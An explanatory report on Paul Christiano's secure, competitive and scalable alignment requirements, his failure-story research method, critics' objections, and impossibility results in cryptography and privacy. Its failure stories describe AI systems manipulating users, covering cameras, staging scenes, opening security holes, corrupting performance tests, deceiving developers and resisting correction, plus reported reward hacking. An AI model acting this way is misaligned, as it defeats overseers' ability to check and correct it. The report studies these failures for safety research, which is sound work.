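# Can alignment be secure, competitive and scalable? Telling fundamental obstructions from unsolved problems

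## What the three requirements ask

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The word refers to what a system is trying to do, not how skilled it is. An assistant who buys apples because he wrongly thinks his employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned, since he is trying to please her. The worry is that a capable system will pursue something other than what its operators want, and researchers disagree about how strong a remedy to look for.

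In a February 2017 post, Paul Christiano proposed an unusually demanding standard for alignment methods. He wanted them to be secure, competitive and scalable, and he thought most research programmes were very unlikely to deliver all three. Christiano, who has a doctorate in statistical learning theory, later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group that he now directs. He wrote in the post that he would rather have readers push back on the strong forms of these requirements than quietly accept milder ones, so this section focuses on the strong forms.

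### Secure

A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the inputs or the environment. Developers can find out that software works well enough most of the time by running it, but that evidence loses much of its value once someone is searching for an input that breaks the program. The Arbital article *AI safety mindset* describes a programmer who is pleased with a cipher called Fast XOR. He imagines an attacker who sees random-looking bits and gives up, rather than one who keeps trying until the cipher is cracked.

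Christiano wants methods that withstand hostile people and also hold up in the least convenient world, where conditions are as bad as if an adversary had chosen them. Showing that a method meets this standard requires an argument about why it works, because trials cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

He limits this requirement in a way that matters a good deal for whether it is feasible. He asks only that a system never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt us, at least while we keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He does not ask it to perform well on every input, which no system does. A year later he described the same distinction as one between benign and malign failures. A delivery robot that meets a flooded street fails benignly if it stalls, and malignly if it turns its full planning ability to some goal nobody gave it. Benign failures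 can still do great damage where the stakes are high, but Christiano thinks it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case.

He concedes that the line is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will exploit the error as fully as it can, and a lapse of competence will end up working against the person.

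Christiano would also settle for security against attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing resources, since a sufficiently powerful attacker can always break in physically. This limit on attackers is reasonable but hard to state mathematically, so it helps less with a security proof than one might hope.

Christiano's reasons for requiring security are partly about the world and partly about research habits. Powerful AI may arrive during a period of acceleration, when there is little time to deploy systems, observe them and repair them. There are also adversaries who would exploit insecure software. That risk is tolerable while machines handle modest sums under human supervision, but much less so once they have primary responsibility for enforcing the law. Christiano worries most about a future in which attackers need only money to launch an attack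 and can earn that money from earlier attacks.

### Competitive

Christiano remarks that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. The competitiveness requirement therefore limits how much developers give up for safety. A competitive method needs few extra resources and imposes few restrictions compared with building the most capable AI by any means. In the strong form, it needs no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation, and it does not rule out particular techniques.

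*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from the month before the post, starts from a "benchmark AI", meaning whatever system actually works. The task is to use that system's ingredients to build an aligned analogue that is nearly as efficient. Each benchmark poses a different problem, so a solution for one kind of system may not work for another. If the analogue falls short, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. The remaining problem is legal and political, and its difficulty depends on how close the analogue came to the benchmark's efficiency.

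In the post's more exact version, Christiano would count a method a success if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, meaning that the fraction of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. For example, if total resources are C and alignment uses C^0.8 of them, the fraction is C^0.8 / C = C^(−0.2).

| Total resources C | Alignment cost C^0.8 | Fraction of total |
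|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10^4 | 10% |
| 10^10 | 10^8 | 1% |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 0.1% |

The absolute overhead grows by a factor of ten thousand per row, while its share of the total shrinks. A method whose overhead was always a tenth of the total would fail the condition at every size.

The condition describes a limit and does not guarantee a tolerable overhead at any particular scale. A fixed overhead of 1% fails because it is linear, yet Christiano said in an older post that a technique that made AI systems 1% harder to deploy would seem great. An overhead of C^0.99 passes, although at C = 10^10 it would use 79% of all resources.

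There are two reasons to require competitiveness. First, people can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but if it isn't, they can't tell how far behind it will fall. If a method forbids some technique, for example, nobody knows how useful that technique will be in ten years. Second, nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because whoever accepts the greatest risk would then have the most efficient systems. Preventing that takes regulation at home and agreement between countries. Christiano expects society to be able and willing to give up some efficiency for alignment, but argues that the more it has to give up, the harder this coordination becomes.

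### Scalable

A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning systems become much more powerful. *Scalable AI control*, the older Arbital post, explains this more fully ("control" was Christiano's earlier word for alignment). Capability has no single scale, so he first considers simple, foreseeable kinds of progress, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer classes of model. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward, the natural end point of this progress is a system that literally chooses whatever output maximises its reward signal.

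Christiano applies this to a simple design in which the user holds a button that delivers reward. The design is fine with a weak learner. But a world-class party planner trained this way has to produce plans that look good to the user rather than plans that are good, and it gains by manipulating or threatening the user. Copying human behaviour fails for a different reason. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a car trained to imitate human drivers adds the same pointless delay no matter how well it learns. It stays about as safe as human drivers, but cars trained on the goal itself outperform it.

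Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last updated in 2016), takes this idea to its extreme by imagining that the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If the result would be catastrophic, he treats that as a bug in the design today, however remote the scenario. He compares it to NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode. Engineers would conclude that the code mishandles some general case, even if the next such alignment were a century away. A system can pass the test either by using unlimited power well or by failing safely, for instance by noticing that it has gained abilities nobody has vetted and suspending itself. A pause button operated by human monitors does not pass, because it relies on capability growing slowly enough for them to react.

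A hand-written reward function fails this test. Let R(x) be the reward the designer wrote for outcome x, and U(x) how good x really is. The system picks the outcome with the highest R among those it can bring about. While the system is weak, there are few such outcomes, and the designer can check that R and U roughly agree on them. As it grows stronger, it can bring about outcomes that nobody checked, and the one with the highest R is likely to be one that R badly overrates. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. A weak robot can earn points only by cleaning, but a stronger one can cover the lens or lock the family out. The reward function would have to become more sophisticated as the robot does, and one written by hand in advance does not. Christiano expects scalability to exclude hand-built starting assumptions about human values as well.

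It is unclear what the test requires of a system made of many parts. In the comments beneath Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a participant (probably Christiano, since a later comment calls him Paul) asks whether such a system must stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others do not. He calls this a nice property but an ambitious one, and doubts that such a large gap would develop unnoticed. The reply is that the design should detect the gap and shut down. How much to demand here depends on a forecast about sudden jumps in ability, and the test was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary.

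### Why the standards are so strict

The 2017 post repeats one reason for making each of the three requirements strict, which is that when the future is uncertain, it is easy to decide that a method will probably be all right. Judging a method leniently requires guessing how hard attackers will try, how large a handicap developers will accept, or at what level of capability the method will fail. The strict versions replace those guesses with questions that people can argue about now.

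The requirements do not imply that lenient methods will fail. In the older post, Christiano guessed that doing nothing special about control would keep pace with actual AI progress. He compared himself to a car company's safety engineer, who learns nothing by assuming that next year's model will include every reasonable precaution. He admits that the requirements may be infeasible, but has pursued them because impossibility is hard to know in advance and a well-understood obstruction would be valuable in itself.

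### Efficient computation, worst cases and hardness assumptions

Arguments about whether the requirements are feasible use many terms from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources a problem takes to solve. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues against the common view that once we know something is computable, how efficiently it can be computed is only a practical question. Efficiency matters for alignment because a safety check that takes billions of years to run is useless.

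Theorists conventionally call a computation efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives sorting a list as an example. A simple method takes about n² steps to sort n items, or 10,000 steps for a hundred items. Trying every possible selection from a hundred items takes 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster could sort a list about thirty times longer, but could extend the exhaustive search by only ten items.

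A method can be quick on typical inputs and slow on a few. Quickselect, a standard way to find, say, the largest number in an unsorted list, picks one entry as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and continues in the part that holds the answer. On a randomly ordered list of a million numbers, it needs a few million comparisons. This is the average case. If it always picks the first entry and the list is in ascending order, each round discards only one number, and the total is about 500 billion comparisons. This is the worst case, meaning the least favourable situation that the assumptions allow. An adversary who knows the pivot rule can supply the bad list every time. If the program picks its pivots at random, the adversary can't predict which list will be slow, and the expected time is short on every list.

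DeepMind (2019) pointed out that the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another measures average performance, while robustness means acceptable performance even in the worst case. If a model fails disastrously on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of showing no failure. Christiano's first requirement concerns attackers who can search for the bad input instead of sampling at random.

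Cryptography needs hardness assumptions because complexity theorists can prove very little outright about which problems are hard. Multiplying 83 by 97 is quick, but recovering the two primes from 8,051 takes some searching. When the primes have several hundred digits each, no known method on an ordinary computer can recover them in a useful amount of time, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. Even the broader question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P versus NP) is open. So cryptographers assume that certain problems are hard and prove conditional results, typically of the form "anyone who could break this scheme efficiently could also solve that problem efficiently". Such a result guarantees security only if the assumption is true, which may depend on the machine, since a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently.

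### Four questions for an impossibility claim

A claim that no method can meet some requirement may be a theorem, an informal argument or a hunch, and people often take it to rule out more than it does. The four questions below are meant to help sort such claims. They are this report's addition and do not come from Christiano or anyone else in this literature.

1. Does the claim cover every system, or the one we choose to build? Quickselect's disastrous case came with a particular pivot rule, and the programmer was free to pick another. An alignment researcher often has the same freedom, because she can train a different model.

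2. Does it exclude exact success only, or near success as well? No fraction equals the square root of two, yet 99/70 is within one part in ten thousand. Christiano allows for this when he says that his goals may prove "almost possible", with only slight weakening.

3. Which assumptions does it need? Besides hardness assumptions, these include what the adversary knows, how much computation each side has, and whether anyone may look inside the system or only test it from outside.

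4. Would it also rule out things we know can be done? Suppose someone argues that people can never verify an answer they could not have found themselves. The same reasoning would show that nobody can check the factors of a 600-digit number, and anyone can do that by multiplying them.

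## The argument for trying until an obstruction is found

One objection to requirements this strict is that nobody could ever meet them. Christiano addressed it in a short aside near the end of *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, the 2017 post that set out the three requirements.

### Two reasons to try

Written as premises and conclusions, the argument goes like this:

1. It is very hard to say in advance whether a goal like this is possible.
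2. Christiano saw no fundamental obstruction to meeting the three requirements.
3. So there is a significant probability that they are feasible, or at least "almost possible".
4. If there is an obstruction, understanding it in detail would improve later research and help society prepare.
5. So the attempt is worth making whether or not the requirements are feasible.

Finding an obstruction would be useful. Suppose somebody proved that every secure method uses at least a tenth of a developer's resources. Researchers could stop looking for methods that use less and work on reaching 10%. Governments would know roughly how large a handicap their rules had to impose on every developer. If the proven minimum were nine-tenths, very different institutions would be needed, which is why Christiano wants to know exactly how impossible the requirements are, as well as whether they are impossible.

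The argument has two gaps. First, the premises do not fully support the step to a "significant probability", since a person may see no obstruction only because few people have looked. Christiano himself says that AI researchers in 2017 rarely considered these requirements explicitly. Second, the last step is incomplete, because an obstruction helps nobody until someone finds it. Most later criticism concerns one of these gaps.

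Someone could accept all this and still prefer to wait until computers are faster and AI is better understood. Christiano answers that anyone who expects more computing power to make the problem easy should be able to solve it now, or at least explain how the extra power would help. A precise enough explanation is already a proposal for a scalable method.

Trying also has a drawback, because researchers who use the requirements to decide what to work on give up other work that might have helped. Christiano used them this way, and very little qualified. For making systems reliable on unfamiliar inputs, he listed just three approaches that seemed able to scale and stay competitive, and he called one of those almost hopeless.

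### Propose, refute, repair

Four years later, in *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described how he conducts the search. By then he had narrowed his goal to avoiding what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a competitive training method where nobody can tell a plausible story about it producing such an AI.

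Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that are hard to know in advance, such as what they learn and how their behaviour changes as they grow. Christiano looks for a method that would work however those facts turn out. He thinks this stricter requirement could make the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also test methods on simple, extreme cases, because a method that works in the worst case has to handle those too.

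His example begins with a simple design that learns from human feedback. The AI watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. Once in use, the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

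The failure story assumes that the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans then gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people cannot see. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras and stage a scene for them. A staged scene can look much better than anything the AI could really bring about, so the search selects a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to stage one. This can happen without anyone building in a wish to deceive, because the developers asked for the plan with the best-looking video.

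Christiano then makes the story more concrete to see whether it still makes sense. Suppose the developers want a design for a new computing cluster. The AI changes some configuration files, which opens security holes that no reviewer understands. It also sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the tests of the cluster's performance so that the design looks like a great success. Adding details like these can reveal that a story contradicts itself or something known about the world. Christiano found that one story about a later proposal failed because it required a computer to simulate itself in full physical detail, but a more complicated version of the story survived.

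He thought this kind of cheating was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and possibly a long way off. A method fails his test if its failure is plausible, even if it is unlikely, so he rejected plain human feedback and looked for something better.

What he does next depends on how the search stands:

| State of the search | Next step |
|---|---|
| No failure story for a family of methods | Try to tell one that breaks the whole family |
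| Still no failure story | Specify the method in more detail, which makes it easier to break |
| A precise method and still no failure story | Build it and see how it works |
| Every known method fails | Design a new one that handles the known failures |
| No ideas for a new method | Check the failure stories for contradictions, and perhaps add an assumption about the world that excludes them |
| Many failure stories and no new method | Combine the stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible |

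The Quickselect program from the previous section is a small example of the same process. Taking the first entry as the pivot is slow on the ascending list, so the programmer switches to the middle entry. A critic then arranges a list so that the middle entry is always the smallest one left. The critic can't construct such a list against random pivots, because a proof bounds the expected running time on every list.

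A reader's comment on *My research methodology* points out that computer scientists already automate this kind of search. The goal is to show that there is a method x that is safe in every plausible situation y. Searching for x and checking every y at the same time is hard, so the program alternates between them. It picks an x and looks for a y in which x is unsafe. If it finds one, it adds that y to a list, finds a new x that is safe in every situation on the list, and repeats the search. It stops when the current x is safe in every y.

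Alignment researchers have no comparable way to know when to stop. The quickselect example ends with a proof about all lists, and a program can sometimes establish that no counterexample remains, but a person telling failure stories can only report that he has run out of ideas. Another commenter objects that Christiano needs a claim about every plausible story, and that finding individual stories quickly does not establish it. Christiano replies that existing proposals are so far from holding up that the distinction does not matter yet. If one did hold up for a long time, researchers would try to explain why no failure story could exist. Even then, he does not expect a proof of safety. At best, he expects some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break the method.

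### A 25–50% chance

Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work, meaning that its critics can't tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", which he thought could justify roughly even odds but not real confidence.

One reason was his own progress. Ten years earlier he would have given a much lower figure, and since then he had come to believe, for example, that people could use AI assistants to judge work beyond their own ability. This is fairly weak evidence. He admits that much of the progress was rediscovering what others knew, and researchers can feel they are making steady progress towards a goal that turns out to be unreachable.

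Christiano also draws on the record of theoretical computer science and mathematics, where, in his experience, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He thinks alignment in practice is a messy engineering problem, but that alignment in the worst case is more like a theory problem. However, theorists usually know exactly what they are trying to prove, while "plausible failure story" has no exact definition. He considers this a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems, but suspects there is a precise problem underneath.

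His third reason is that modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, so a simple alignment method might do the same. Finally, he has a strong sense that people could avoid egregious misalignment if they knew what they were doing. This last reason drew the sharpest criticism, discussed below.

Christiano describes a second kind of "victory condition" in case no method can be found. The failure stories for particular methods might turn out to be instances of one general story about why alignment fails. He hopes that this story would at least identify the extra assumptions about the world that any working method needs.

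A commenter called Ofer gives something close to a general story of how any competitive scheme could fail if it uses AI helpers to build or check more powerful systems. A good helper has to be capable enough to be useful, but simple or weak enough that people can rule out egregious misalignment without relying on other helpers. If no system has both properties, developers will at some point train a helper that they cannot check, and it may be egregiously misaligned. Ofer compares this with evolution, which produced early mammals too limited to help and humans too complicated to check, and apparently nothing in between that was both useful and checkable.

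The story shows what would go wrong if no such helper existed, but it gives little reason to believe that none exists, since evolution did not select for one. Ofer anticipates this objection and answers that developers don't know how to search for one either, which is true but describes an unsolved problem rather than an obstruction. The story still partly achieves what Christiano hoped for by identifying an assumption that schemes of this kind depend on.

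### The risk of finding neither

The main objection comes from a commenter, probably the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, on Christiano's 2019 republication of the 2017 post. He argues that the requirements are very hard to satisfy and do not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome, and that if they are impossible, this will be very hard to discover. Researchers could spend years trying to make systems secure without finding either a method or an obstruction. Meanwhile, ordinary AI systems might prove robust enough never to fail catastrophically, and most of the work would have been useless.

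Christiano starts from the premise that it is hard to tell in advance what is possible. The commenter objects that it may still be hard after years of effort, in which case there would be no obstruction to learn from. He says the objection comes from his own pessimism about conceptual thinking, which he considers the main way to find such an obstruction. Putting it that way makes him less sure of the objection, because conceptual thinking has occasionally mattered a great deal.

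An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for searching depends on the chance of finding neither a solution nor an obstruction. Suppose a solution is worth 100 units, an understood obstruction is worth 30, and finding neither is worth 0. The same researchers could produce 20 units with other work. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a solution and an obstruction are equally likely.

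| Chance of neither | Chance of a solution | Chance of an obstruction | Expected value | Gain over other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 45.5 | +25.5 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 26 | +6 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 13 | −7 |

The search is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding neither a solution nor an obstruction is below about 69%. Christiano and his critic could agree on the value of each outcome and still disagree about whether to search, because Christiano expects an answer while his critic expects years of inconclusive work.

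The results also depend on the values assigned to the outcomes. If there is a 50% chance that ordinary systems would have been safe anyway, a solution is worth only 50 units on average, and the middle row falls from +6 to −4. But an inconclusive search may leave a collection of clearly described failures that other researchers can use. If that collection is worth 10 units, the bottom row rises from −7 to +1.

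Christiano's 2021 post gives mixed evidence about how likely an inconclusive search is. He says that if he finds no method, he will probably identify some "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. That suggests a small chance of finding nothing. But he also sees a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter. The two remarks are compatible only if a hard case can fall well short of a big insight, and then it may also be worth less than a real obstruction. His response is to do theoretical and applied work in parallel, and he expects applied work eventually to take far more resources even if the theory succeeds.

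There is now some evidence on whether ordinary systems are robust enough. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes egregious misalignment that arose from the reinforcement learning environments used to train production models, where the models were reward hacking (getting reward by cheating instead of doing the task). This kind of failure is therefore not just hypothetical, but the critic's scenario requires only that ordinary systems never fail catastrophically. Misbehaviour that developers notice and correct is compatible with that.

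### Does silence count as evidence?

The first version of the 2021 post called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable whatever the facts about neural networks. A commenter, almost certainly Yudkowsky, called this a bizarre description of what happens by default when a system optimises for almost anything. He thought a newcomer would conclude that a developer had to add unusual code to produce the failure. In his view, avoiding the failure requires a design that no one can currently describe in enough detail for an ordinary machine learning engineer to outline the program.

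Another commenter replied that most possible bridge designs would also fall down, yet anyone can make money by betting that real bridges will stand. Yudkowsky answered that this argument depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can do the equivalent for AI.

Christiano reworded the passage but kept the claim behind it. He compared egregious misalignment to a computer that starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger after unzipping a malicious file. Insecure code may well do this by default, but it is so far from what the programmer wanted that careful programming should be able to prevent it, whatever the details of compression. He has no such intuition about bridges, and sees no reason it should be possible to design one that stands even in the worst case. He thinks a programmer whose software searches for ingenious ways to kill them has made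 an avoidable mistake.

Christiano also explained that most of his optimism about AI comes from sources other than new alignment theory, which he guessed might remove 25–50% of the total risk. A larger part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was that he thought "winging it" was much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. This comes close to the critic's scenario, in which ordinary systems hold up without a worst-case guarantee. Christiano can think that outcome quite likely and still want insurance in case it doesn't happen.

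Yudkowsky's point about sketches fairly describes an unsolved problem. Whether it is also evidence of an obstruction depends on how likely it is that someone would have found a sketch by now if one were possible. A calculation with invented numbers makes this clearer.

Suppose that the requirements are as likely to be feasible as not. If they are feasible, there is an 80% chance that nobody has found a solution yet. If they are infeasible, there is a 70% chance that nobody has found the obstruction yet. Imagine 1,000 such problems:

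- 500 are feasible, and 400 of those are still unsolved.
- 500 are infeasible, and in 350 of those the obstruction is still unknown.

A researcher who has seen neither a solution nor an obstruction is facing one of 750 problems, of which 400 are feasible. The probability that the problem is feasible is therefore 400/750, or about 53%, up from 50%. The lack of a solution and the lack of an obstruction nearly cancel out.

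Christiano's remark that he saw no obstruction therefore supports his conclusion only weakly. Most of the "significant probability" has to come from what he believed beforehand, so his intuitions about feasibility matter a great deal. Yudkowsky's reply can be read as a challenge to the 80%. If a feasible problem had a 60% chance of yielding a solution by now, only 200 feasible problems would still be unsolved, and the probability would fall to 200/550, or about 36%. Someone who thinks researchers would probably have found any obstruction by now should raise the probability instead.

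Years without an answer are stronger evidence about how long the search will take than about feasibility. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half of all such problems are quick to settle and half are slow. A quick one has a 60% chance of being settled either way within ten years, and a slow one has a 10% chance. After ten years without an answer, the probability that the problem is slow rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. The critic's scenario can therefore become considerably more likely even when the odds of feasibility barely change.

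### When a failure story should count

Shah liked the 2021 procedure but asked how Christiano decides when a failure story is convincing enough to make him look for a new method. He had noticed that Christiano seemed to take one difficulty with an earlier proposal seriously only several years after people first raised it. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He said he could always tell a failure story for every version of that proposal he had, but he had changed his mind about how much the proposal would need to change.

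In a later exchange, Shah tests this low bar with a story in which developers constrain an AI for all the circumstances they can think of. The AI learns a rule that works in those circumstances but fails when something they did not consider happens. Since nobody can consider everything, this would seem to rule out every method. The same story would also rule out every other technology that people use safely, which is a warning sign by the last of the four questions in the previous section.

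Christiano wants a story to continue until something terrible happens, and to explain why it happens. A rule that fails in a new situation usually just produces poor results, so a story about egregious misalignment has to say what the AI learned, why that did well in training, and why it leads the AI to turn against people later. He keeps adding details until he finds a contradiction or becomes fairly sure he won't. He admits that this takes discretion, since nobody can specify every detail of a large model. Shah agreed, and said he could not apply the method himself because he did not share the intuitions it depends on.

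How plausible Christiano requires a failure story to be affects both of the outcomes he hopes for. If even very implausible stories count, every proposal fails, and a supposed obstruction may show only that nobody can foresee everything. A bad method can survive a stricter requirement because its critics lack imagination. One commenter thinks alignment researchers are too reluctant to exclude stories by assumption. He would accept a design if its remaining failures were very unlikely and experiments could support that estimate. This standard is reasonable for accidents but less so for security, because an attacker may search for the conditions that the designer considered too unlikely to matter.

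Christiano cites modern cryptography as a precedent for working with such loose standards. Its founders also began with stories, about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. Wei Dai, another commenter, asks why that history doesn't make Christiano more pessimistic, given that people have broken systems with security proofs. Christiano replies that such attacks usually exploit something the proof was never meant to cover, and that theorists could have described most of them beforehand if anyone had cared enough to ask. He says he might become more pessimistic if someone walked him through cases where the analysis itself was wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

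## Impossibility proofs in mathematics and computer science

Christiano is optimistic partly because he thinks theorists surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't, although he admits in *My research methodology* that he can't say exactly which problems this covers. If it covers worst-case alignment, the long, inconclusive search that his critic fears would be unusual. The histories below give examples of how theorists found out why they couldn't solve a problem, and show how long it took.

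### Program obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand how it works. A company could use it to sell a program without revealing its algorithm, and someone who trained an AI model could use it to hide a flaw from inspectors, as discussed in the section on hidden triggers.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman hoped to use program obfuscation for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Nobody yet knew how to build such a system. Diffie and Hellman argued that one might exist because a programmer could take an ordinary encryption program, with the key inside, and scramble it until nobody could extract the key. Everyone could then encrypt by running the program.

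*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) defines this hope exactly. The scrambled program must compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger and slower. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever an attacker can efficiently work out from the scrambled program, he could also work out by feeding inputs to the original and reading the outputs, without seeing its code. There was some reason for optimism, because programs are hard to analyse. For example, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

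The paper's main theorem is that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The proof uses something that an attacker can do with a program's text but not with a sealed box, which is to give it to another program as input. Choose two secret strings at random, α and β, each k bits long, and write two programs:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and a row of zeros otherwise.
- D takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

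An attacker who has scrambled versions of C and D can run D on C and get 1. This works however well the programs are scrambled, because scrambling doesn't change what they compute. If someone replaces C with a program Z that always outputs zeros, the attacker almost certainly gets 0, so he can tell C from Z.

He can't do this with sealed boxes. The box containing C returns zeros unless he enters α, and if k is 100, each guess has about one chance in 10^30 of being right. The box containing D doesn't help either, because to get a 1 from it he would have to write a program that outputs β, which he doesn't know.

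The definition concerns one program at a time, so the proof joins C and D into a single program with a switch that selects which half to run. The attacker separates the halves and runs D on C. The proof is harder for programs that accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the scrambled version of C may be too long to give to D. The proof for this case uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and whose existence is a hardness assumption. The theorem about efficient obfuscators doesn't need that assumption, because an efficient obfuscator would itself provide one-way functions. If there are no one-way functions, there are no efficient obfuscators either.

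Barak and colleagues also showed that the theorem holds for obfuscators that need to hide only one bit, for those that may occasionally make mistakes in reproducing the function, and, if one-way functions exist, for those with unlimited computing time. However, the theorem concerns obfuscators that work on all programs, and they call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Cryptographers already knew how to obfuscate some very simple programs, such as one that accepts a single password.

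The theorem did not rule out public-key encryption, which was what Diffie and Hellman wanted. It was achieved using number theory within about two years of their paper. Someone who had found the counterexample in 1976 would have undermined the best available argument for public-key encryption, and could easily have concluded that it was impossible.

The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal. An indistinguishability obfuscator takes any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, and scrambles them so that no efficient attacker can tell which result came from which program. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. The counterexample does not rule out this goal, because C and Z compute different functions and the definition covers only pairs that compute the same one.

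The usefulness of such an obfuscator is less obvious, since the definition does not name any secret that stays hidden. Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient one would hide roughly as much as any other obfuscator could. They saw a "(very slight) hope" of building one, because an impractically slow version exists. It goes through all programs of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the input, so two equivalent programs produce exactly the same result.

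Nobody had a plausible efficient version of indistinguishability obfuscation until 2013, when Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published a candidate. Its security depended on new, little-studied assumptions, and other cryptographers later broke several of the tools that it and its successors used. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proved that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible if four better-studied problems are hard.

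One of these assumptions is that noisy linear equations are hard to solve. A computer easily solves a hundred linear equations in a hundred unknowns, but larger systems seem to become infeasible to solve when each equation contains a small random error. Another assumption concerns equations where only a small share contain errors, but those errors can be large. The remaining two concern certain algebraic groups and a very simple kind of random number generator. The proof needs strong forms of all four, under which even attackers with far more than polynomial time fail. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about groups. The construction runs in polynomial time, but that can still be much too slow to use.

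### Privacy in statistical databases

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius considered a definition of privacy under which published statistics would reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without them. He did not think a statistical agency could achieve this, but he had no proof. In 2006, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork published a proof that it was impossible, which she had found with Moni Naor, in *Differential Privacy*.

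In her example, a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little about her height from this alone, but he can calculate it once he looks up the average in the database. Leaving her out of the database would not have prevented this.

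The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with a coded message. A useful database tells people something they could not have predicted, so its answers contain some unpredictable bits. Suppose four of these bits are 1011, and someone who knows the data wants to leak a four-bit secret about a person, 0110. He compares the two strings, writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and publishes the result, 1101. To a reader without the database, all sixteen possible secrets remain equally likely. A reader with the database can compare 1101 with 1011 in the same way and recover 0110.

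Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this if the answers stay useful. The leaker may not know exactly which noisy answers the reader will see, but a fuzzy extractor produces the same random-looking string from slightly different copies of the data. The proof therefore also rules out approximate solutions. But it assumes that the attacker might have any background information, including a hint from someone who has seen the data. A database that returned pure noise would satisfy Dalenius's condition but would be useless.

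The result is striking because cryptographers had already achieved something very similar for encryption. A cipher has "semantic security" if an eavesdropper learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form that he couldn't have learned without it. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined this property five years after Dalenius's paper, and ciphers that have it exist under standard hardness assumptions. Dwork explains the difference by pointing out that the intended recipient of an encrypted message has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a database, the legitimate user and the attacker may be the same person, so the attacker also gets whatever information makes the answers useful.

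Her response was to change the question from what a database reveals about someone to how much difference that person's own record makes. Let K be a randomised procedure that produces the published answers, and let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ in at most one person's record. K has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

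With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If an insurer relying on the published statistics has a 10% chance of refusing Terry Gross when her record is absent, including her record raises that chance to at most about 11%. The attacker in the height example still learns her height, but he would have learned it even if she had not taken part.

A simple way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise in proportion to the largest change one person can make to the answer. One person changes the number of people with diabetes in a town by at most 1. For ε = 0.1, the noise typically shifts the answer by about 10 in either direction. This hardly matters if 5,000 people have diabetes, but it would swamp the count for a single street.

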